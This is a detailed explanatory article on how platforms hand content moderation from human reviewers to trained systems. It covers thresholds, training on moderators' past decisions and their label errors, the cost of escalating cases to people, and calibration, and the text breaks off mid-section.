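# Content moderation systems that learn from past decisions and leave people only the disputed cases

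## How moderation passes from people to a trained system

Content moderation means checking what people post on an online platform against the platform's rules and acting on the posts, comments, videos and accounts that break them. Large platforms long relied on people for most of this work, with automatic filters for spam and copies of known illegal images. Platforms recorded many millions of these moderators' decisions and have since used them to train neural networks, which are programs with many adjustable numbers that a training procedure tunes until the output matches the examples. On some platforms the network now makes most of the decisions, and people handle the cases that are uncertain, disputed or appealed. The handover is the step at which a class of decisions passes from moderators to the automated system. Most of the trouble with these systems comes from errors that appear after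 the handover, when nobody reviews the typical decision any more.

### From a written rule to an appeal

A usable moderation rule, such as one against bullying, can take a few months to develop. YouTube first gives draft guidelines to its most experienced moderators and asks them to separate violating videos from harmless ones. If they do this accurately, the company extends the trial to hundreds of moderators with different backgrounds and languages, and revises the wording until the larger group does about as well. The results then help train the model, which would get contradictory examples if moderators interpreted the rule differently.

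The model gives the comment a score between 0 and 1 for how likely it is to break the rule. At Meta, which owns Facebook and Instagram, a separate enforcement system then chooses whether to delete the post, demote it so that fewer people see it, or send it to a human review team (Meta, 2022). The simplest way to choose is to set thresholds, which are cut-off points on the score. To use invented numbers, a platform might remove everything above 0.95, leave up everything below 0.5, and escalate the rest, which means sending it to a person. *An Advocate’s Guide to Automated Content Moderation* (Kayyali, 2025) describes hate-speech models that send a post to a reviewer at a lower level of confidence and remove it automatically only at a very high one.

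With a score of 0.62, the donkey comment goes to a person. Meta's *How review teams work* gives bullying as an example of content that a model can't classify with confidence, since the answer often depends on the relationship between the two people. The reviewer should have the right language and subject knowledge, and can pass the case on to specialists. Suppose she decides that the comment is bullying, removes it and marks the policy it broke, as Meta's *How technology helps prioritize review* describes. Her mark is a label, a recorded decision that the model later learns to reproduce. The writer of the comment may appeal, and on YouTube a person reviews the appeal. If it succeeds, the platform restores the comment and now has two opposite decisions about it on record.

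### Why "99% accurate" can mean very little

If the comment was a joke between friends, taking it down was a wrongful removal, meaning action against content or an account that breaks no rule. Leaving it up would have been a missed violation if it was real bullying. Statisticians call these false positives and false negatives, respectively.

Making a system stricter or laxer usually trades one error for the other. Meta's 2022 account illustrates this with three images. The first contains a false claim about public health. The second is a screenshot of the first, with a computer's menu bar added. The third looks nearly identical, but two changed words make its headline true. A system that matches images loosely will take down all three, and at Meta's scale loose matching removes millions of harmless posts. A system that matches strictly will fail to recognise the screenshot.

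Accuracy, the share of all decisions that are right, is a poor guide to how often a system misses violations or wrongly removes harmless videos, because violations are rare. TikTok removed about 188.3 million of the more than 42.2 billion videos that users published between April and June 2026, roughly 0.4%, according to company figures in allAfrica's *Kenya*. Removals are not the same as violations, but the proportion can serve as an example. If 40 of 10,000 videos break a rule, a system that never removes anything is right 99.6% of the time, while a trained model that finds 36 of the 40 and wrongly removes 1% of the harmless videos is right about 99.0% of the time.

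| | Removes nothing | Trained model |
|---|---|---|
| Violations removed | 0 | 36 |
| Missed violations | 40 | 4 |
| Wrongful removals | 0 | about 100 |
| Accuracy | 99.6% | 99.0% |
| Recall (share of violations found) | 0% | 90% |
| Precision (share of removals that were right) | no removals | 26% |

The useless system has higher accuracy than the trained model, which is 99% accurate but wrong in nearly three of every four removals it makes. Kayyali warns that a platform could tell a lawmaker its model is "99% accurate" and mean any of these measures.

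Even a more careful phrase can be ambiguous. TikTok (2021) put the "false positive rate for automated removals" at 5%. If that means 5 of every 100 removals were wrong, precision was 95%, which is respectable. In statistics, though, a false positive rate is normally the share of harmless items wrongly removed, and 5% of the harmless videos in the example above would be about 500 wrongful removals, compared with 40 violations. TikTok almost certainly meant the first, but readers have to infer that from the size of the numbers.

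### The stages of handover

At first, people decide everything. King and Gotimer (2020), both directors at Facebook, recall in *How We Review Content* that in the company's early years users reported what they thought was inappropriate, and staff reviewed and removed the reported items one at a time. Facebook stored the decisions, but they made an uneven set of examples. Meta says that reviewers spent the vast majority of their time on user reports, often about content that was mild or clearly allowed, and that many of their decisions were of little use for improving the technology.

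In the next stage, the model scores content and flags what looks suspicious, and a person decides. Meta's 2022 description of how it introduces new enforcement technology fits this stage. A new type of technology may start with low confidence about whether a post breaks the rules. Reviewers make the final decision, and the technology learns from each one, becoming more accurate after thousands of decisions. The description does not explain how Meta checks that the technology's accuracy rises with its confidence. The next stage depends on this match between confidence and accuracy, known as calibration.

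YouTube keeps most categories of content at the advisory stage, where a model only flags a video and a moderator confirms or rejects the flag before the company acts. To explain why, the company gives the example of a speech by Hitler at the Nuremberg rallies. The speech may break the hate-speech rule when shown alone but would probably be allowed in a documentary that condemns the Nazis, and a moderator spots that difference more easily than a model does.

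At the third stage the model decides the clear cases. Facebook had handled spam this way for years when King and Gotimer announced in August 2020 that automated systems would review content first for all types of violation. The system could remove a post when it was nearly certain of a violation, and it queued less certain cases for people to review. Many clear cases are repeats of the same image or text, posted thousands of times, and one decision can settle them all. When a user reports a post that Meta's technology can analyse, the technology also decides whether to act, without a reviewer.

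The order of the queue matters a good deal at this point, since reviewers never reach the end of it. Avadhanula, Abdul Baki and colleagues (2022), in *Bandits for Online Calibration*, give the formula that Meta used to value the removal of a violating post:

value = (predicted future views + a constant) × severity

The constant keeps a very severe post with few viewers from ranking at the bottom. A mild violation that few people will see scores low, and a person may never review it. King and Gotimer acknowledged this consequence of the change.

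At the last stage, people see only cases that are uncertain, disputed, high-stakes or appealed. TikTok is close to this stage. Automated systems made about 183.3 million of its video removals in the second quarter of 2026, or 97.4%, and people made the other 5 million or so. The company's safety staff take the more complex and disputed cases, including some that users have reported, according to 1news.az's *TikTok removed about 600,000 videos in Azerbaijan*. TikTok also sends appeals to moderators, and may send them videos with many views. The 97.4% excludes the 42 billion videos that stayed up, which no workforce could have checked one by one.

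At this stage, people still write the rules, label content (especially kinds that past decisions do not cover), hear appeals, and audit the system by judging a sample of its decisions again to see how often it was wrong. King and Gotimer expected reviewers to move towards appeals, training and quality measurement as automation grew. In Meta's *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026), which accompanied the company's latest rollout, people still make the final decision on appeals against disabled accounts and inform law enforcement.

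A platform is usually at several of these stages at once. Its moderation of spam can be years ahead of its moderation of bullying, and the work covered by a new rule moves back towards the first stage because nobody has yet made decisions under that rule.

### Why platforms hand decisions over

The reason usually given first for passing moderation to a trained system is volume. Avadhanula and colleagues report that in December 2021, around 15,000 people reviewed over 2 million items a day for Meta, or about 130 each if all of them worked every day. Users were sharing billions of items daily, so reviewers saw at most about one in a thousand. To check two billion items a day at the same pace, Meta would have needed some 15 million reviewers. Volume was still a problem in the spring of 2026, when TikTok's users published around 460 million videos a day.

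This argument proves less than platforms tend to imply. It shows that a machine has to do the searching, because people cannot search everything, but it leaves open whether a machine must also do the removing. TikTok's 188.3 million removals in a quarter come to about 2 million a day, roughly the number of items Meta's reviewers were handling daily in 2021. A workforce of that size could perhaps have looked at every removal before it took effect, although videos take longer to judge than comments, and reviewers would also have had to see the flagged videos that turned out to be harmless. This is impractical mostly because of cost and delay.

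Concrete figures on cost are rare, but Avadhanula and colleagues give one. In August 2021 they tested a better way of ordering Meta's review queue. With the same number of reviewers, it raised the total value of the reviewed content, as calculated by the formula above, by 13%, though the uncertainty was wide (0.9% to 25.2%). To get the same gain from the old method, Meta would have needed about 780,000 more hours of review a year, the work of roughly 400 full-time staff. Handing the decisions themselves to a trained system saves more than reordering the queue, and Meta (2026) says that it will rely less on outside vendors as its newer systems take over.

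Speed matters because a harmful post does more damage as more people see it. A post that waits a day for a reviewer may already have reached most of its eventual audience. TikTok took down 92.7% of the videos it removed in the second quarter of 2026 within 24 hours of posting, and 99.5% before any user had reported them.

The last reason to automate moderation is to spare the reviewers, who spend their days looking at violence and abuse, often for little pay. EFF, a digital-rights group that has criticised automated moderation for years, considers this the main benefit of automation, but adds that the people who label examples for the models face much the same material. Automation therefore moves some of the exposure from reviewers to labellers, and reduces the total only to the extent that one label can replace many later viewings.

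The pandemic sped up this shift. In 2020 it abruptly cut the number of moderators at work while social media use rose, and platforms relied on automation to fill the gap. EFF argued at the time that the measures should be temporary. In July 2026 it called them a permanent feature of how platforms govern speech.

### What "self-learning" means

People often call such systems self-learning, a term that covers two arrangements. A system that is self-learning in the strict sense updates continuously. Each new reviewer decision, or each small batch of decisions, changes the numbers inside the model without an engineer having to start the process. Under periodic retraining, engineers collect the recent labels, train a new version of the model, test it and replace the old one. The model doesn't change between versions, however many decisions reviewers make.

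Platforms' public descriptions tend to blur the difference between a model that changes by the minute and one that engineers retrain every few months on accumulated labels. YouTube writes that its models "continuously learn" from moderators' feedback, and Meta writes that its technology can learn from each human decision. Both statements fit either kind of model equally well.

The engineering account by Avadhanula and colleagues suggests that at Meta, at least in 2022, the second reading was closer to the truth for the main models. Retraining these took considerable expertise and effort, and so happened only periodically. What did change quickly was a thin layer on top. Meta ran many risk models side by side, some trained on reviewers' past labels and some no more than hand-written rules that looked for certain phrases. Their scores were not comparable, since 0.8 from a nudity model and 0.8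 from a hate-speech model could mean quite different things. The layer therefore divided each model's scores into bands and multiplied the scores in each band by a weight:

weight = Σ(score × severity) / Σ(score²)

The sums cover posts that people have reviewed, and severity is how serious the reviewer found the violation, or zero if the post breaks no rule. When a model keeps giving high scores to harmless posts, the numerator stops growing, the model's weight falls, and the posts it flags move down the queue. The system recalculated the weights every five minutes and gave each decision less influence with every hour that passed.

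This approach proved useful when a wave of racist comments targeted Black football players after a European Championship final. The abuse relied on emojis that are harmless in other contexts, so the existing models had few signals to detect it, and retraining them would have taken too long. Engineers wrote a small new model that looked for those emojis together with talk of football. The weights could then adjust to how often reviewers agreed with it, and would fall once the trend had passed.

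The layer that learned continuously chose which posts people would look at first, but removed nothing by itself. The models beneath it stayed fixed until somebody retrained them. A practical reason to keep them fixed is that engineers can test a model before they release it, and the result still describes the model a month later. If the model rewrote itself every few minutes, it would soon be not quite the one they tested. The drawback is that a fixed model goes on applying the language and rules of the period its labels came from until somebody retrains it.

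## Learning from a platform's past decisions

Retraining begins with the decision log, the platform's record of what its moderators did. On Reddit, where volunteers run separate communities called subreddits, the log shows each action, the moderator who took it, the post or user it concerned and sometimes a reason. In *The Gray Area*, Alipour, Phadke and colleagues (2026) studied 4.3 million actions from 24 subreddits and found an interpretable reason for only 16% of the comments. A model trained on such a log therefore learns mostly from decisions without interpretable reasons.

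### From the log to a score

The raw log entries make poor training examples. Bots took 44% of the actions in those subreddits, in some cases by matching words against a list, and a network trained on their decisions would partly learn to imitate the list. Almost 40% of the comments were in the log only because moderators had put the whole conversation under review, so a model can learn little from those entries about the comments themselves.

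Some comments also carry two opposite decisions, like the bullying comment whose writer wins an appeal. In *On Positive Moderation Decisions*, Samory (2021) discarded such comments from a similar collection of Reddit logs. Alipour and colleagues kept them and treated the last decision as the right one. Their data give some support for this, since human moderators who reversed a colleague had on average 51 more days of experience. Discarding the comments gives cleaner data but leaves the model without examples of the hardest cases.

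Engineers then split the log by date. *Deep Learning for User Comment Moderation* (Pavlopoulos, Malakasiotis and Androutsopoulos, 2017) trained models on about 1.45 million comments that readers posted on Gazzetta, a Greek sports site, between January 2015 and early October 2016. It tuned and tested them on comments from the following five weeks. A random split could have put copies of the same insult in both the training and test sets, so a model could have scored higher by memorizing them. A split by date is also closer to real moderation, where a system learns from past comments and judges new ones.

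During training, a formula called the loss measures how far the network's score p for a post is from the label y, which is 1 if the moderator removed the post and 0 if the moderator left it up. The usual formula, which the Gazzetta models also used, is cross-entropy:

loss = −[y × ln(p) + (1 − y) × ln(1 − p)]

For the comment that scored 0.62 and that a reviewer then removed as bullying, y = 1, so the second term disappears and the loss is −ln(0.62), or about 0.48. For each adjustable number in the network, the training procedure calculates whether raising or lowering it would reduce the loss, then moves it slightly in that direction. If the score rises to 0.70, the loss falls to 0.36. If the reviewer had left the comment up, the loss at a score of 0.62 would have been −ln(0.38), or about 0.97, and the same procedure would have pushed the score down. Training repeats this over the whole log,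 usually several times, and stops when the loss no longer falls on a set of posts held back from training.

The loss grows steeply as the model becomes more confident in a prediction that contradicts the label. A score of 0.99 on a post that the reviewer left up gives a loss of 4.6, nearly ten times the loss for the bullying comment. Such a large loss helps training when the model was wrong, but harms it when the reviewer made the mistake.

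Minimizing the loss in this formula makes the score an estimate of how often moderators removed similar posts. Suppose the network cannot tell 1,000 posts apart, and moderators removed 200 of them. The network has to give all of them the same score, p. Their average loss is −[0.2 ln(p) + 0.8 ln(1 − p)], which is lowest at p = 0.2, the fraction that moderators removed. The calculation uses the moderators' decisions without checking them against the platform's rule.

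### Three ways to use the log

The oldest approach is to train a classifier, a network whose only output is a score for each post. The best Gazzetta model processed a comment word by word and gave more weight to the words that mattered most for the decision. Pavlopoulos and colleagues paired rejected and accepted comments at random and measured how often such a model gave the rejected one the higher score. Guessing would give 50%. The model reached 76.2% with 100,000 training comments and 79.6% with the full 1.45 million. A list of suspicious words drawn from the same 100,000 comments reached 61.6%.

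A small community may not have enough decisions of its own to train on. *Crossmod* (2019) describes a system for Reddit that pooled past removals from many communities and combined the verdicts of several classifiers. It was 86% accurate at detecting comments that moderators would remove. The four moderators who reviewed its output said they would have removed 95.3% of the comments it flagged, yet 98.3% of those comments were still online. *SLM-Mod* (2024) found that a small language model trained on one community's decisions sometimes did even better in another community than one trained on that community's own decisions.

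A platform can also fine-tune a large language model, which has already learned from a huge body of text, by training it further on moderation decisions. Meta's newer moderation models learn from reviewers' past decisions, according to The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast*, which summarises reporting by the *Financial Times*. *VLM as Policy* (Lu, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) describes the most detailed public design, KuaiMod, which the Chinese video platform Kuaishou runs.

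KuaiMod doesn't learn from the raw log. Kuaishou sampled 50,000 videos from a six-month period, choosing ones that users had reported often, disliked heavily or attacked in the comments, along with well-liked videos for contrast. Experienced moderators labelled them afresh, and 24,562 of them made up the training set for the published tests. A large model then received each video with its label and wrote out a step-by-step argument leading to that label. A smaller model learned to produce the whole argument, with a loss that is again cross-entropy, now averaged over the N pieces of text in the answer:

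loss = −(1/N) × Σ ln P(next piece | video, pieces so far)

The smaller model then trained on pairs of right and wrong answers about the same video, which made the right answer more likely relative to the wrong one. Together, the rounds of training raised its accuracy on 1,000 test videos from 52.7%, hardly better than a coin toss, to 92.4%. GPT-4o, a leading general-purpose model of 2024, reached 76.2% without training on Kuaishou's cases.

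The test was easier than real moderation, however. It contained only videos on which the annotators had agreed, and 42% of them broke a rule. KuaiMod found 84.6% of the violations and wrongly flagged 1.9% of the harmless videos. If only 40 of every 10,000 videos broke a rule, as in the example based on TikTok's removals, the same rates would produce about 34 correct removals and 189 wrongful ones. Kuaishou avoided much of this problem in its live trial by applying KuaiMod only to videos with more than five user reports.

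The written arguments improved accuracy, which fell to 86.7% when Kuaishou left out the step that explains each label. But the large model sees the label before it writes the argument, so it can produce a plausible defence of a wrong label. Kuaishou had the model check its own work and people correct the faulty cases, but this helps only when someone notices the error.

The newest approach is to give a language model the written rules along with the post. OpenAI's *Introducing gpt-oss-safeguard* (2025) presents two freely downloadable models for this purpose. OpenAI points out that a traditional classifier is never given the policy and has to infer it from what the removed examples have in common. Gpt-oss-safeguard takes the policy as input each time and returns a verdict with its reasoning. The policy can cover, for example, chatbot conversations or posts about cheating on a gaming forum.

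OpenAI still used past decisions to train Safety Reasoner, the internal tool on which it based its gpt-oss-safeguard models, rewarding it for matching the judgments of human experts. A platform can also use past decisions to test a draft rule, by running it on posts with trusted labels, looking at the disagreements and revising the wording. OpenAI's *Performance and baseline evaluations of gpt-oss-safeguard-120b and gpt-oss-safeguard-20b* (2025) describes a similar test of the models themselves, in which a model had to apply several policies to each text and was marked correct only if it got every policy right. The larger model scored 46.3%, compared with 32.5% for the model OpenAI built it from.

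OpenAI also acknowledges that a classifier trained on tens of thousands of good labels can outperform gpt-oss-safeguard, and that reasoning over every post is slow and expensive. In some areas, it therefore runs small classifiers first and sends Safety Reasoner only the content they identify as relevant.

A platform can show the model past decisions as examples, either instead of describing the rule or in addition to it. Majumdar, Paul and colleagues (2026), in *Can Foundation Models Moderate Online Content?*, compared detailed rules with examples on posts from Bluesky, a social network that publishes its moderation labels. They used F1, a score that combines precision and recall and runs from 0 to 1. On randomly chosen posts, the best model scored 0.60 with the detailed rules and 0.59 with ten typical examples for each type of violation. Bluesky's own system scored 0.22 because it missed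 most violations. Fewer than 30 of the random posts broke a rule, so the tie between rules and examples is only approximate. For the commercial models, using examples cost roughly three times as much as using the written rules.

A platform that wants to moderate from written rules, though, must first write down much of what its moderators apply without stating. *Decoding the Rule Book* (2025) reports that Reddit moderators' stated rules rarely capture all the criteria they use. Bluesky's short descriptions of each violation were also incomplete. When Majumdar and colleagues gave the models only those descriptions, the models flagged far too much, and adding the detailed conditions and exceptions roughly halved the number of flags.

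### What each needs when a rule changes

Suppose a platform decides to allow blunt posts about dating as long as they describe one person and don't generalise about men or women. A classifier then needs retraining on posts labelled under the new rule. A fine-tuned language model does too, but it may need fewer of them. KuaiMod, for example, updates daily from a few hundred new cases, mostly ones where its verdict conflicted with users' reactions. In principle, a model that reads the rules needs only an updated version of them.

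*CaseLaw* (Lu, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested a change much like this one on Xiaohongshu, the Chinese platform also known as RedNote. Twenty expert moderators labelled 50,000 posts for hostility between men and women on a four-level risk scale. New exemptions then changed the correct label of 10,000 posts.

CaseLaw keeps a library of 40,000 labelled past cases and finds the 16 most similar to a new post. Each of these that is similar enough counts as one vote for its label. If none is similar enough, the post goes to a person. When the rule changes, moderators relabel the affected cases, but the networks that describe and compare posts do not change. The table gives average precision and recall over the four risk levels.

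| Method | Old rule: precision / recall | New rule: precision / recall |
|---|---|---|
| Language model with the policy in its prompt | 50% / 50% | 46% / 46% |
| Fine-tuned language model | 77% / 77% | 65% / 66% |
| Fine-tuned model that also looks up past cases | 80% / 79% | 66% / 66% |
| CaseLaw with relabelled cases | 85% / 84% | 83% / 83% |

A platform would presumably see the same 12-point drop in the fine-tuned model's precision between a rule change and the next retraining. Looking up past cases didn't protect the other fine-tuned model, which suggests that fresh examples cannot easily override what a model learned in training. The model that worked from the written policy lost little, but it was already weak, and even after the change it did much worse than a model trained on the old rule. It was fairly small, and a stronger model might do considerably better.

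CaseLaw's developers designed both the method and the test, so the size of its lead may not carry over to other platforms. The method avoids retraining when rules change, but moderators must still judge which past cases need new labels. If the changes were spread evenly, about 8,000 of the 40,000 library cases needed one. To find them, moderators search by keyword and by similarity to a few typical posts, then inspect the results.

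### What moderators did and what was right

A log records what moderators did, which is not always what the rules required. Majumdar and colleagues judged 1,000 posts that Bluesky had labelled as harmful and agreed with the label on 83.7% of them. They also judged 1,000 unlabelled posts that closely resembled the labelled ones and considered 34.6% of them harmful.

The researchers chose equal numbers of posts from nine categories and then looked for near matches, so these figures are not error rates for Bluesky as a whole. They also judged each post without the surrounding conversation, and Bluesky's moderators may have been right about some replies that looked harmless on their own. But six of the nine categories came from automated tools, so a model trained on this record would copy those tools' mistakes as well as people's.

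Wrong labels have several causes, which call for different remedies. *From Ground Truth to Measurement* (2026) distinguishes errors caused by an ambiguous item, an annotator's consistent tendencies, and working conditions. Haste is one such condition, and a tired reviewer may remove a joke at the end of a shift that she would have left up in the morning. Instructions from management can also shift the labels for a whole period. Gazzetta sometimes told its moderators to be stricter, for example during violent events, and its log does not show which days those were. Labels can also become wrong because the rule they correctly followed has since been replaced.

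Enforcement can be uneven across languages and dialects. A reviewer who doesn't know a dialect may take an affectionate insult for abuse, and colleagues with the same background tend to make the same mistake. Posts that nobody reported may never get a label, and a model that treats them as approved learns a distorted picture of what is allowed.

Suppose a log contains 4,000 harmless posts in one dialect, and reviewers removed 800 of them because of a shared mistake. A model that copies the reviewers perfectly repeats all 800 wrongful removals, yet its accuracy measured against the log is 100%. A better model that leaves every post up scores 80% because it disagrees with the log on those 800 posts. An engineer who used these scores to choose between the two would pick the worse model.

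The 800 errors would show up only in a comparison with reference labels, which are careful judgments by several expert reviewers, and only if those reviewers understood the dialect.

### Why some errors average out

Defenders of these systems can reply that a model need not copy its teachers' mistakes. If reviewers err at random, the model sees similar posts with different labels and learns the overall tendency, and so can end up more consistent than any single reviewer. This is correct, and it follows from the way cross-entropy turns the share of removals into a score. Whether it rescues the 4,000 posts depends on how the 800 errors came about. Suppose that the system removes everything above 0.5:

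| How reviewers came to remove 800 harmless posts | Score the model learns | Posts the model removes |
|---|---|---|
| By chance, from all 4,000 | 0.2 for every post | 0 |
| They removed all 800 posts that contain a certain phrase | 1 with the phrase, 0 without | 800 |
| They removed 800 of the 1,000 posts that contain the phrase | 0.8 with the phrase, 0 without | 1,000 |

In the first row, the model corrects every mistake because nothing in the posts predicts which ones the reviewers got wrong. In the second, the phrase predicts the mistakes perfectly, so the model learns the phrase and repeats them. In the last row, the model makes more mistakes than the reviewers did. They left up 200 of the posts, perhaps because a few of them knew the dialect, but the model removes all 1,000. A stricter cut-off of 0.95 would send these posts to people instead, but most reviewers would make the same mistake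 again.

More data does not correct a consistent bias in past decisions, since ten times as many posts judged with the same habits would lead to the same scores. *Rater State Bias in RLHF Preference Data* (2026), which concerns the human ratings used to train chatbots, likewise says that networks often tolerate a good deal of random error in their labels, but that standard training does not remove an error that leans in one direction.

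Both things seem to have happened at Gazzetta. Five annotators relabeled 1,500 of the test comments without being told to be strict, and the share of rejected comments fell from 29% to 22%. The best model agreed better with the new labels than with the log it had learned from. The chance that it ranked a rejected comment above an accepted one was 79.7% under the log's labels and 84.7% under the new ones. Some of the moderators' inconsistency had evidently averaged out.

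The model ranked comments better than the quality of the decisions it learned from would suggest, but it still rejected too many. Pavlopoulos and colleagues had set its cut-off using comments with the original labels, and had deliberately given priority to keeping abuse off the site. When the model decided every comment by itself, only 48% of its rejections were right according to the five annotators.

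### Repairing the labels

Relabelling a whole log would take as much work as moderating everything again, so platforms have to choose which labels to check. One method is to check labels that differ from those given by models. In *VModA* (2025), a study of image moderation, annotators re-examined pictures when at least three models had given a different label from the original. This finds careless errors with little work, but misses any error that the models also make.

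CaseLaw instead adds new cases from the moderation log to its library in batches, and accepts a batch only if moderators who review a random sample of it agree with at least 95% of the recorded labels. That standard is sensible for a batch as a whole, but it can hide poor treatment of one group. If the 4,000 dialect posts were part of a batch of 200,000, the 800 wrong labels would make up only 0.4% of it, and the batch could easily pass even though one in five of the harmless dialect posts was mislabeled. Sampling each language and dialect separately would expose the problem, provided the reviewers could understand the posts properly.

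Platforms can also reduce labeling errors by having several reviewers label each item and taking the majority view. If each reviewer is wrong 20% of the time and their errors are independent, a majority of three is wrong 10.4% of the time and a majority of five 5.8%. But if all the reviewers misread a phrase in the same way, the majority is wrong too, and their agreement makes the label look more reliable than it is. *JABER* (2026), a method for checking labels that people and language models have produced together, therefore allows that judges may agree either because the label is correct or because they share a bias.

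Who the reviewers are can matter more than how many there are. One reviewer who speaks the dialect a post is written in may understand it better than four colleagues who outvote her. *NUTMEG* (Ivey and Gauch, 2025) proposes a statistical method that uses annotators' backgrounds to filter out careless labels while keeping disagreements between groups. On artificial data with such disagreements built in, it recovered the correct labels better than traditional methods of combining votes. A platform would still have to decide whose judgment should count for which posts.

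Labels that were accurate when they were made can become wrong when the rules change. The simplest remedy is to discard all labels from before the change, or to use only recent ones, as Kuaishou did with its six months of videos. Either approach shrinks the training set. When CaseLaw's developers cut its library from 40,000 cases to 1,000, its average F1 fell from 83.8% to 64.0%. A short window most affects the detection of rare violations, since a platform may see only a handful of them in six months.

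It is usually better to discard or relabel only the decisions that the new rule affects. In the Xiaohongshu test, four in five labels stayed correct, so discarding the whole collection would have wasted them. A platform can be this selective only if it records which version of which rule each moderator applied. CaseLaw keeps such a history of its label changes.

Test labels also become outdated, which affects even a model that reads the current rules. Before OpenAI tested gpt-oss-safeguard on texts it had labelled in 2022, it had to adapt one of its policies, which had changed since then. Otherwise, the model would have lost marks for correctly following the new rule.

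## Choosing which cases go to a person

The usual way to choose cases for people is to set two thresholds on the model's score. With the invented cut-offs of 0.95 and 0.5 from earlier, the system decides posts that score above 0.95 or below 0.5 and sends the rest to a person.

### Two thresholds and some alternatives

Raising the upper threshold reduces wrongful removals, and lowering the lower threshold reduces missed violations. Either change widens the band between them, so reviewers get more cases.

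Some systems use one threshold. *PinSieve* (2026) describes a production tool for finding low-quality content that passes everything below a cut-off and sends everything above it to people. Its operators choose the cut-off to meet a target for the share of bad items that the tool passes, and they keep auditing a sample of what it passed. Such a system can't wrongly remove anything by itself, but people have to review the obvious violations as well as the doubtful ones. *Lost in Moderation* (2025) describes another option, in which customers of commercial moderation services use a single cut-off and send a person only the content that scores close to it. This is in effect the two-threshold rule, with one threshold on each side of the cut-off.

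A platform that buys its scores from an outside service may receive several for each post, such as scores for weapons, rude gestures and the presence of minors. It must turn them into a single decision under its own policy. Son, Lew and colleagues (2022), in *Reliable Decision from Multiple Subtasks through Threshold Optimization*, search for the combination of thresholds that works best. If the policy changes, the platform can search again without retraining the models behind the scores.

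A system can decide which posts to escalate without using a classifier's score. CaseLaw, the system tested on Xiaohongshu that judges a post by similar past cases, sends a post to a person when no past case is similar enough. According to *Case as Judge* (2026), which describes the system, each stored case has its own similarity threshold, so some cases require a closer match than others. Posts that remain tied between two labels also go to a person, though no ties occurred in the test. This method can catch a post unlike any past case that an ordinary classifier might still score at 0.98.

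A high score is not reliable evidence that a post is hate speech. *The Enforcement and Feasibility of Hate Speech Moderation* (2026) examined the tweets with the top 0.5% of hate scores in each of several languages and countries. On average, 38% of them were merely offensive, meaning profane or aggressive without targeting a protected group. Others quoted hate speech without endorsing it. A platform that banned only hate speech and automatically removed these tweets would have been wrong more than a third of the time. To measure how often a given score is right, a platform needs a sample of posts with trustworthy labels.

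### When a review is worth its cost

Thresholds are often round numbers, but a platform can derive them from what mistakes and reviews cost. Let *m* be the probability that the model decides a particular post wrongly, *h* the probability that a reviewer does, *L* the cost of a mistake and *c* the cost of a review. If the system decides alone, the expected cost is *m* × *L*. If a person decides, it is *c* + *h* × *L*. The platform should escalate when the first is larger, which gives the rule:

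(*m* − *h*) × *L* > *c*

Suppose that a mistake costs $2, a review costs 10 cents and reviewers are wrong 8% of the time. The system would remove the bullying comment if it decided alone, and if the score of 0.62 is accurate, it would have a 38% chance of being wrong. A review would reduce the expected cost of mistakes by (0.38 − 0.08) × $2, or 60 cents, which is more than the review costs, so the comment should go to a person. A post that scores 0.97 should be left to the system, because the model has only a 3% chance of being wrong and a review would add 10 cents to the cost and make a mistake more likely. The break-even point is a model error of 0.08 + 0.10/2 = 0.13, so posts that score between 0.13 and 0.87 should go to a person.

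These thresholds are symmetrical because both kinds of mistake cost the same in the example. For threats of violence, a missed violation might cost $8, while a wrongful removal still costs $2. By the same reasoning, the thresholds fall to about 0.03 and 0.70, so the system removes posts more readily and rarely keeps a doubtful one without human review.

The same calculation can be run backwards to infer from a platform's thresholds how it weighs each kind of error. If the thresholds are 0.5 and 0.95 and we assume for simplicity that reviewers never err, the lower threshold implies that a review is half as bad as a missed violation, and the upper one implies that a review is a twentieth as bad as a wrongful removal. The platform is therefore treating a wrongful removal as ten times as bad as a missed violation, even if nobody there chose that ratio.

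In practice, *h* varies from post to post, and platforms seldom measure it. The burden of a review also varies, because other posts wait while a reviewer handles one. *Learning to Defer in Congested Systems* (2024) proposes a rule that accounts for this delay. *L* is the most open to dispute. A company may count only the customers it expects to lose, while a user who wrongly loses an account over a joke would set *L* much higher.

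### A million posts a day

Two measures describe how such a system divides the work. Coverage is the share of cases it decides without a person, and selective risk is the error rate among those cases. Consider a platform with a million posts a day, a coverage of 95% and a selective risk of 0.5%, whose reviewers are wrong about 8% of the cases they receive:

| | Posts | Error rate | Errors |
|---|---|---|---|
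| Decided by the system | 950,000 | 0.5% | 4,750 |
| Decided by reviewers | 50,000 | 8% | 4,000 |
| Total | 1,000,000 | 0.875% | 8,750 |

The reviewers' error rate is sixteen times the system's, mostly because they get the hardest cases. Yet more than half of the errors are in posts that no person reviewed. Lowering the system's error rate from 0.5% to 0.3% would prevent 1,900 mistakes a day, almost as many as the 2,000 that halving the reviewers' rate would prevent. A manager who sees only the error rates might miss this and spend the whole improvement budget on the reviewers.

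The reviewers are still worth having. They get 4,000 of the 50,000 escalated posts wrong, but if the model would have been wrong about 30% of those posts, or 15,000, the reviewers prevent a net 11,000 mistakes a day, one for every four or five reviews. Nearly all of this benefit comes from choosing the right posts, because the model would have been wrong about only some 1,000 of 50,000 posts picked at random.

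*Measuring and Improving Model-Moderator Collaboration using Uncertainty Estimation* (Kivlichan, Lin and colleagues, 2021) compares two ways of choosing which comments people review. One sends them the comments with the highest scores. The other sends the comments whose score, *p*, is closest to 0.5, which are those with the largest value of *p* × (1 − *p*). The researchers trained models on comments from Wikipedia's discussion pages, then tested them on other Wikipedia comments and on comments from about 50 news sites. Reviewers could see between 0.1% and 20% of the comments.

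Sending reviewers the uncertain comments gave better combined results at every level of review capacity. It raised the share of reviews that corrected a mistake by more than 30 percentage points. On the Wikipedia comments, the choice of which comments to review mattered more than any change to the model. This makes sense because a comment that scores 0.99 is usually a violation that the system would have removed correctly without review.

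The advantage did not hold when reviewers could see a large share of the comments. Sending them the highest-scoring comments then corrected more mistakes per review, probably because these models wrongly flagged more comments than they missed. And if a platform lets only people remove content, it has to send them the clear violations as well. The experiment also assumed that reviewers make no mistakes, since it simulated them by replacing the model's answer with the recorded label. That assumption is generous for the comments with scores closest to 0.5.

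### Calibration and temperature scaling

The cost rule needs an accurate probability of error, so the model has to be well calibrated. If decisions made at 97% confidence are right only 80% of the time, the rule will keep back cases that reviewers should see. Confidence here means confidence in the decision the system would make, so a score of 0.03 means 97% confidence in keeping the post.

To measure calibration, researchers sort decisions into bands by confidence, take the gap between confidence and accuracy in each band, and average the gaps:

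calibration error = Σ (share of decisions in the band) × |accuracy − average confidence|

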